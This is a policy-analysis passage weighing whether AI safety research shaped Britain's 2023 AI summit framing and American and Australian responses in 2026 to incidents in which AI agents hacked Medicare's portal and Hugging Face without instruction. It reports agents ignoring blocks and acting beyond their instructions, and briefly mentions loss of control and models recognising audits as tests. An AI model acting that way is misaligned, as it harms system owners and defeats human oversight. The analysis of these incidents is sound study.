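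Rishi Sunak's warnings about weapons, terrorism and crime may have had a different source from his warning about loss of control, which the discussion paper covered. The government published its risk report in three parts, as the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* explained, and one part drew on intelligence assessments of generative AI up to 2025. Those assessments could account for the nearer dangers in his speech.

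### What the quotation shows

In his speech Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement in full, including its claim that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". He attributed it to hundreds of leading experts and did not name the Center. The quotation proves that whoever wrote the speech had seen the statement, and makes it very likely that the statement helped to justify what Sunak said about extinction.

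The quotation shows less about the research behind the statement. The statement is a single sentence that gives no argument, does not explain how AI could cause extinction, and does not mention loss of control. A reader could accept it purely because of who had signed it. Sunak's explanation suggests that he did so, since he told his audience that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of the risks. The quotation is therefore evidence that he was relying on the authority of the companies and scientists.

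To connect the speech to the research, an evaluator would have to show that conceptual work had persuaded the people who signed. For some of them there is good evidence. In 2015 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog as the best thing he had seen on the subject. He wrote this eight years before he met Sunak, so he was not trying to impress him. Hinton, by contrast, explained in 2023 that he had thought machines more intelligent than people were decades away, and that the abilities of recent language models had changed his mind. The arrival of those models seems to have made the risk urgent for him, whatever he had read before.

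Chains like this make up much of what we have called carried ideas. Researchers developed an argument, some future company heads accepted it, and their signatures later gave a politician a reason to repeat the conclusion without the argument. Each link adds doubt, because Altman might have come to worry about AI without Bostrom's book, and Sunak might have quoted some other warning if this one had not existed.

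Sunak, or his speechwriter, seems to have absorbed the researchers' reasoning as well as their conclusion. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations building it, that competition pushed them to build the best models as quickly as possible, and that even they did not always know what their models might become capable of. Researchers had made these points at length, and the officials who wrote the discussion paper cited several papers on the danger of a race between developers. Sunak used the points to argue for government testing, which is better evidence of influence than repeating a phrase would be. But several people work on a prepared speech, and it is better evidence of what a government is willing to argue than of what its leader believes.

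### Reasons that had little to do with the argument

Sunak also had political reasons to focus on existential risk. ITPro Today reported that Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said the Prime Minister had chosen this focus to avoid duplicating the work of other forums, such as the G7. The G7 had just unveiled a code of conduct for AI companies, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. A British summit on bias or privacy would have added little to either.

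White's explanation could easily be true, and research could still have played a large role. White explains why Sunak picked extinction from a list of possible subjects, while the four hypotheses concern how extinction got on the list. If Sunak mainly needed a subject that nobody else had claimed, the research may have mattered because it had already produced one, along with experts who could staff a taskforce. White also had a diplomatic reason to put it this way, because he was explaining to Americans why the British had not simply followed their lead.

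The economic motive also remained. Sunak told the Royal Society that making Britain a leader in safe AI would attract jobs and investment, which is close to the white paper's reasoning about public trust. His remedy placed few demands on the companies. They gave the government access to their models voluntarily, and in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (27 October 2023), officials recorded that they had "encouraged" companies to publish their safety policies. The next week, ten companies, ten governments and the European Union joined the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on working together to test models. China had agreed to the Declaration but was not among them.

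In the white paper, ministers had cited the CLTR in raising the possibility of making developers report models above a certain size. That idea also came from people worried about extreme risks, but it would have burdened the companies, and Sunak left it out of his speech. This looks like Johnston's finding that Chinese officials accepted the arms control agreements that constrained them least. It suggests that the companies' interests, or Sunak's dislike of regulation, limited the ideas' influence.

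Sunak invited China to the summit despite objections from within his own party, including from his predecessor, Liz Truss. Chace defended the invitation in *The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety*, arguing that only two countries really matter in the AI industry. If Sunak had wanted only a flattering event for British technology, he could have avoided the argument by leaving China out. He would have had a stronger reason to accept the criticism if he believed that AI could threaten everyone, though he might also have invited China to make the summit as big as possible.

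The United States is a useful comparison because ChatGPT and the published research were equally available there. The US government gave more attention to present harms and issued a broader executive order, while Britain made extreme risk the main subject of its summit and gave loss of control its own discussion, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). If events alone had produced the British framing, we would expect the American one to be more similar. The difference must come from something local, such as Sunak's need for a distinctive role or the people around his government.

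Critics attributed the change to a network associated with effective altruism, a movement that encourages its members to work on the problems where they can do the most good and that has funded a lot of AI safety research. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, noted complaints about the summit's "narrow cast list" and its "doom-laden focus" (Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*). The critics' testimony is useful as a list of names and meetings to check, but it is weak evidence that the network was decisive. It might seem to be a smoking gun under Befani's rule, because the critics disliked the influence they described, but a story in which a small movement captured the Prime Minister also helped them to discredit the policy.

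Ministers, by contrast, had an incentive to make the change look smaller. In her foreword to *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation government response*, published in February 2024, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, described her approach in the white paper as "strongly pro-innovation and pro-safety". An evaluator who interviewed her that spring might have concluded that little had changed.

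Academic and think-tank writing has not settled the question. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the summit put long-term risks at the front of the debate, and the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* assesses what the summit achieved. Neither investigates what caused Sunak's framing to change.

### How likely is each explanation?

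We can put rough numbers on the four hypotheses: events alone, lobbying without the ideas, carried ideas, and ideas met directly. All the figures below are judgements made after the evidence was known, so they illustrate how the parts of the argument fit together but can't serve as the kind of test Jacobs recommends.

Each hypothesis starts at 0.25. The first piece of evidence is that officials had already cited alignment work and named existential risk in March. The second is that the Prime Minister's office listed existential threats on 24 May. The third is that Sunak quoted the extinction statement in October and gave the developers' warnings as his reason to act. The probabilities for each piece are conditional on the earlier pieces. The discussion paper is excluded because officials would probably have written something like it under any of the hypotheses once Sunak had chosen his subject.

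| Hypothesis | March references | Statement of 24 May | October quotation | Posterior, central figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events alone | 0.4 (0.2–0.6) | 0.15 (0.05–0.3) | 0.3 (0.2–0.5) | 0.045 |
| Lobbying without the ideas | 0.4 (0.2–0.6) | 0.10 (0.05–0.2) | 0.3 (0.2–0.5) | 0.03 |
| Carried ideas | 0.6 (0.5–0.7) | 0.5 (0.4–0.6) | 0.7 (0.6–0.8) | 0.525 |
| Ideas met directly | 0.8 (0.6–0.9) | 0.5 (0.4–0.6) | 0.4 (0.3–0.5) | 0.40 |

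The result depends mostly on the second column. A Prime Minister alarmed by ChatGPT would naturally talk about jobs, fraud and disinformation. If research had not influenced him, even indirectly through a newspaper, he would have had to think of existential threats himself or get the idea from science fiction. The figures of 0.15 and 0.10 reflect a judgment that this was possible but unlikely.

On the central figures, our confidence that research contributed is about 0.93. It falls to 0.56 if we use the highest figure in each range for the first two hypotheses and the lowest for the other two, and rises to 0.99 if we do the reverse. So the evidence favours a contribution from research even on the least favourable figures, but only slightly. The two versions of that contribution have similar probabilities whichever figures we use, so we can't say with any confidence whether Sunak's circle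 got the ideas from researchers or from people who had listened to researchers.

The most useful record would be the briefing that officials prepared for Sunak before the meeting of 24 May. It might cite a safety paper or summarise a conversation with a researcher. If the probability of that is 0.5 under direct contact, 0.1 under carried ideas and 0.02 under each of the other two explanations, finding it would raise confidence in direct contact from 0.40 to 0.79, and the sceptic's confidence that research contributed at all from 0.56 to 0.94. The briefing might instead rely entirely on the company heads' public warnings. If the probability of that is 0.5 under carried ideas and 0.1 under each of the others, finding it would lower confidence in direct contact to 0.13. The briefing might also show whether Sunak had seen the extinction statement before its publication.

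A briefing would not show how much the research contributed. The probabilities are consistent with Sunak holding an AI summit even without the research, but about cybercrime and economic opportunity, in which case the research changed only the subject. They are also consistent with him leaving the white paper as it was without the research. The research would matter far more in the second case, and the main evidence on that case is indirect. In March, four months after ChatGPT's release, his ministers were content with the white paper.

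### From safety to security

The framing outlasted Sunak in a different form. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. In January 2025 it published a plan for economic growth through AI, which it had commissioned from Matt Clifford, the technology entrepreneur who had helped Sunak organise the Bletchley summit. Clifford worked on quite different framings for the two governments, which is a reason to be careful about attributing either to him.

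In February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit that followed Bletchley. A few days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the remit Sunak had promised in 2023, when he said the institute would explore everything "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

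The institute continued to study loss of control, the risk that models might escape human oversight, and in July 2025 it started a fund for alignment research. Counting ministers' speeches that year would have shown the subject fading, even though the officials who worked on it stayed in their posts. In October 2025 MI5 also warned about loss of control, and Lord Fairfax later cited the warning in Parliament. Sir Ken McCallum, the agency's head, added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", according to the House of Lords Library.

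By the end of 2026 AI risk was back in the Prime Minister's speeches, and Andy Burnham went further than Sunak, who had called loss of control unlikely and offered voluntary testing. The letter that Burnham read to the Liaison Committee came from the directors of the institute that Sunak had founded. If conceptual research helped to create that institute, it may also have contributed indirectly to Burnham's warning, through a channel that did not exist before 2023. An evaluator studying Burnham's change of view would therefore have to include that channel, and check whether the directors were passing on an older argument or reporting results from their own tests.

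## What if incidents come first, as in the United States in 2026?

When Rishi Sunak began warning about AI in 2023, he had no serious AI accident to cite. American officials changed their language in autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. An evaluator who credits research with that change has to consider the simpler explanation that officials reacted to news of the break-ins.

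### The order of events

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity |
| 18 or 19 June | An OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not notice |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models |
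| 28 July | Employees in the AI industry issued a letter |
| 10 September | OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 24 September | Australia's government made the Medicare breach public |
| 25 September | The United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China |
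| 29 September | Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 4 October | Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy |

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the dates of the July attack. Amodei's essay called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and for countries to cooperate. Trump, by contrast, had dismissed guardrails earlier in September, and on the day of the accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

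The June order can't have been a response to the Hugging Face attack. The Medicare breach happened before that attack, but Australian officials learned of it two months afterwards. By then they could already have read about agents breaking into other people's systems.

### What changed in the official language

From the start of Trump's second term, the White House presented regulation as the main obstacle. In the January 2025 fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (White House, 2025), officials called Biden's AI order "dangerous" because it hindered innovation. That December, in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump accused Biden of trying to "paralyze this industry".

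By June 2026 President Trump had added national security to his concerns about AI. In his order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), he told agencies to strengthen their defences against cyberattack and invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*.

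The table compares that order with the accord and with remarks by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the new task force. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord at length, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported Clayton's remarks.

| | Order, 2 June | Accord, 29 September | Clayton, 17 October |
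|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Criminals and adversaries who attack computer systems, some of them using AI | Models that hack in unintended ways, alongside cyber, biological and chemical threats | AI products that break into websites |
| Urgency | Deadlines of 30 to 60 days for agencies, but no slowing of industry | No deadline | Recommendations within 120 days, without holding developers back |
| Remedy | Voluntary access to models, with licensing ruled out | Voluntary internal controls, outside auditors and board committees | Mandatory reporting of incidents, under consideration |

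The description of the threat came to include hacking that nobody intended. In June, Trump told the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents", so a person was always directing the agent. In September, the companies promised controls to stop their models hacking when nobody had intended it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, linked this wording to incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. This danger is still narrower than what researchers mean by loss of control. The older description also survived. According to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, one of Clayton's tasks is to plan for "SI-enabled threats", a phrase that again suggests a tool used by someone else.

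Urgency hardly changed. At the signing, Trump cited competition with China as the reason to hurry, saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The remedy is harder to judge. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) argues that the White House had moved towards lighter regulation since June, even though concern about safety had grown. But the June order remained in force, so the accord added company audits to government testing. The clearest move towards compulsion was one that Clayton was only considering in October.

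The change in vocabulary was the largest and the least informative. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, presents the new name as a better expression of the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The legal definition of AI did not change, so the new name covers existing systems such as spam filters. Researchers use the word for a stage that is still theoretical, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains, and many of their arguments about losing control start from there. An evaluator who counted mentions of superintelligence in agency documents would find an enormous rise after 29 September, but it would not be evidence that officials had taken up the researchers'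 arguments.

### How an incident gets its meaning

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington to study why governments take up some subjects and not others. He described three streams that flow mostly independently: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. Now and then a problem becomes pressing or the politics shift, and a policy window opens. People with a proposal ready then try to attach it to the problem before the window closes.

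Kingdon found that a crisis or disaster seldom puts a subject on the agenda by itself. It usually reinforces a worry people already had, serves as an early warning that later evidence has to support, or adds to a run of similar events. He also thought that academics and other researchers had more effect on the options officials considered than on which subjects got their attention. If that holds for AI, research will rarely explain why a government acted in September rather than March. Its influence is more likely to show up in how officials describe the danger and what they propose to do. Proving that an incident set the timing would then do little to weaken the claim that research mattered.

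Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, compared different kinds of "focusing event" in *After Disaster* (1997). An organised community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to press for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable community at the time, and Congress talked mainly about relief. Congress had argued over an oil spill law for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, and it passed one within about 18 months. The spill ended the deadlock, but much of the law's content came from the earlier debate.

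Officials could understand the Hugging Face attack in at least three ways. If it was an ordinary hack, the victim should patch its systems and the police should look for a culprit. If it was a loss of control, a system acted beyond anyone's instructions, and the remedy is to test for that tendency, limit what such systems can reach and perhaps slow development. If it was a faulty product, the manufacturer should pay for the damage and report the defect. Clayton took the third view. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, and he rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its developer. He could have drawn this view from product liability law without any AI safety research.

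An incident and an idea can be contributory causes of the same response. The published arguments about AI escaping control were available in June, but the White House did not ask companies to guard against it then. The incidents prompted the response, but a break-in does not force a government to ask for audits of a model's alignment. An evaluator who wants to credit the research should look for the part of the response that would have been different if the same incident had happened without the research.

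### Did American officials already have the concept?

The American government had written down a version of the concept long before July 2026. Biden's order of October 2023 called for scrutiny of models that might evade human control through deception, among others. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but in *America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, his White House recommended investing in research on AI control. Senator Mark Warner called parts of Trump's June 2026 order a rehash of Biden's, according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*.

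So the concept passes the test of having reached the government before the incidents. But the people who drafted the accord may not have come across it or taken it seriously. In June, officials wrote specifically about AI agents that break into computers, but still assumed a criminal was behind each one. Similarly, in March 2023 British officials mentioned existential risk but did not change their policy. In both countries, the ideas were not enough without something to make them urgent.

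It also matters who first described the incidents in the researchers' terms. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Anything officials wrote in those four days would be valuable, because they may still have thought they were dealing with ordinary criminals. After that, the descriptions came mostly from people close to safety research. OpenAI announced a review of "misaligned model activity". In August METR, a research group that tests AI models, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. People do not usually ask about the reasoning of hacking software.

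In the accord, signed a month later, the companies promised to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models. An official who knew only that a website had been hacked would not have come up with "alignment". Ten years earlier, the word would have been close to a smoking gun for the influence of safety research. But by 2026 every large AI company used it, so any text they helped write would probably contain it, even if nobody in the White House had thought about what it meant. If drafts of the accord exist, an evaluator should check when the word was added and whether the passages around it resemble Amodei's essay or the employees' letter of 28 July.

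The evidence would be better if officials had reasoned with the concept, for example by worrying about audits that a model could recognise as tests. Clayton's account of what he told Anthropic after its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department suggests no such worry. He told the company to help those affected, patch their systems and prevent a repetition, which would be sensible advice after any software fault.

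### Australia's Medicare breach

Australia offers a comparison because its government had to describe a similar incident but did not sign the accord or rename the technology. If Australian officials without the same exposure to safety research had seen the incident only as a hack, that would suggest the American description came from the research.

Before the disclosure, ministers spoke about AI mostly in terms of growth and fairness. In a statement on Anthony Albanese's website, Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, hoped technology would bring "shared benefits" for workers and said AI needed an enforceable social licence. After the disclosure, Albanese, the Prime Minister, told reporters that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" when the portal blocked it. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks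 Medicare web portal*.

Both men described an agent that ignored limits, which is close to the idea of losing control, and neither used technical vocabulary. This counts somewhat against the claim that officials would have missed the point without the research, because much of it seems visible from the facts alone. But the exposure test works badly here, because Australia had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and had its own AI Safety Institute. Its ministers also spoke two months after the Hugging Face attack, by which time OpenAI had already called such behaviour misaligned.

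Comparing officials within the Australian government is more useful. On 23 November a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged by date. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" on 10 September by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs about cybersecurity. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found the message about a day and a half later and began "triaging the notification". Over the next few days they investigated a "potential vulnerability" and worked on repairs. The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. The security staff had treated the incident as a flaw in a server, but less than a week after his office heard, Albanese was describing an agent that would not take no for an answer.

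Someone, perhaps the AI Safety Institute, may have supplied that description in between, which would be evidence that research had an influence. But the two groups' different jobs could also explain why they described the incident differently. Staff who handle vulnerabilities look for vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had used that word in its email. A Prime Minister facing the press has to explain what happened in terms that viewers will understand. An evaluator may be able to tell which account is right by searching the released messages for the first mention of the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the server's weakness.

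The amount of attention the breach received is also informative. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists it alongside earlier breaches. The attack on Medibank, a private health insurer, compromised the data of around 9.7 million current and former customers, and the attack on MediSecure, a prescription service, exposed the details of around 12.9 million people. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen any patient records, and Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Yet Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reports that Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained about it to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman.

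The harm done can't explain that. The intruder's identity probably does, but it might have mattered for several reasons. The incident may have been the first in which an AI agent hacked a government website, and novelty attracts attention even without a theory behind it. OpenAI is also an American company that had known about the breach since August. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported Albanese's complaint about the delay in telling his government. He would have had reason to protest the delay even if the intruder had been a careless employee.

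Australia's remedies were also mixed. The minister responsible for the portal, an old system, asked for its data to be moved to a better protected site, as she might have after any hack. The government also set up a taskforce to ask whether the law was "fit for purpose" given what AI could now do, and by December it expected to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who works alongside the AI Security Institute, treated the same incident as a question of human control, which fits the idea that exposure to research shapes what officials see. But his view may also reflect his position, since he was not responsible for the portal and did not have to calm the people whose health scheme it served.

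### What did the companies want?

In the American case, the companies disclosed the incidents, supplied much of the language and signed the accord. They also had a great deal to lose from strict regulation, so lobbying is an explanation that deserves to be taken at least as seriously as research. The strongest evidence for it is the terms of the accord. There is no government-appointed auditor and no agreed method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Many of the companies already had internal safety teams. They had also made voluntary safety commitments to Biden in 2023, before any of these incidents, which suggests that they tend to offer this kind of remedy whatever the problem.

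This evidence is limited because Trump already opposed binding rules. He had ruled out licensing in the June order, and he would probably have preferred a voluntary arrangement even if no company had asked for one. The cut from 90 days to 30 in the June draft looks more like the result of pressure, since somebody evidently objected to the longer period, but that could have been a company or an official who shared its view.

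It is also hard to see why companies that wanted only light regulation would advertise the danger of their own products. They may have had little choice, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, or they may have hoped for rules that would burden their rivals. Amodei's call to slow down is harder to explain as lobbying, since a slower pace would restrain Anthropic along with everyone else. His critics can reply that firms that agree to slow down together avoid an expensive race, and plaintiffs have sued AI companies under antitrust law, alleging that they coordinated to "pace" development.

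Applying the four hypotheses from the British case shows how little we can conclude from the public evidence. The outcome to explain is that by 29 September the White House had begun to treat unintended hacking by AI models as a threat. Each hypothesis starts at 0.25, and the probabilities are again judgements made after the fact.

| Hypothesis | Accord mentions alignment | Remedy is voluntary | Posterior |
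|---|---|---|---|
| Events alone | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Lobbying without the ideas | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| Carried ideas | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.39 |
| Ideas met directly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

Confidence that research contributed rises from 0.5 to about 0.64, compared with 0.93 in the British case. The 0.64 assumes a 0.5 probability that company lawyers would write "alignment" into a document purely because it is the usual word. If that probability is 0.8, confidence falls to 0.54. The voluntary remedy barely distinguishes between the hypotheses, because Trump's dislike of regulation makes it likely under all of them.

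The three parts of the framing probably had different causes. The incidents best explain the timing and the new attention to agents that act without instructions. Company interests and Trump's own views together explain the remedy well enough. Research most plausibly influenced how the companies and METR described the incidents, and through them some of the accord's wording. Whether research affected what any American official believed is still unknown.

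### Records that are still closed

An evaluator would most like to know who drafted the accord. It is only one page long, so a first draft in a company's files would point to lobbying or to ideas the company carried to officials. The text might help to show which. A first draft from a White House adviser who had read the METR investigation would point to direct contact with the research. Outsiders can't check this soon. The public can't request a president's records until five years after he leaves office, and he can keep confidential advice closed for up to twelve. For Trump's second term, that means January 2034 at the earliest and possibly 2041.

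The antitrust suits may produce relevant documents sooner, because plaintiffs can ask a court to make companies hand over their correspondence, including any emails about what they wanted from the accord. But the lawyers will ask for evidence of collusion, so messages about where a concept came from may come out only by accident.

Clayton's task force has to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about 1 February 2027. Trump said that the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Researchers are not on the list as a separate group. If the report discusses loss of control in detail, an evaluator should start with what the companies and the public interest groups submitted.
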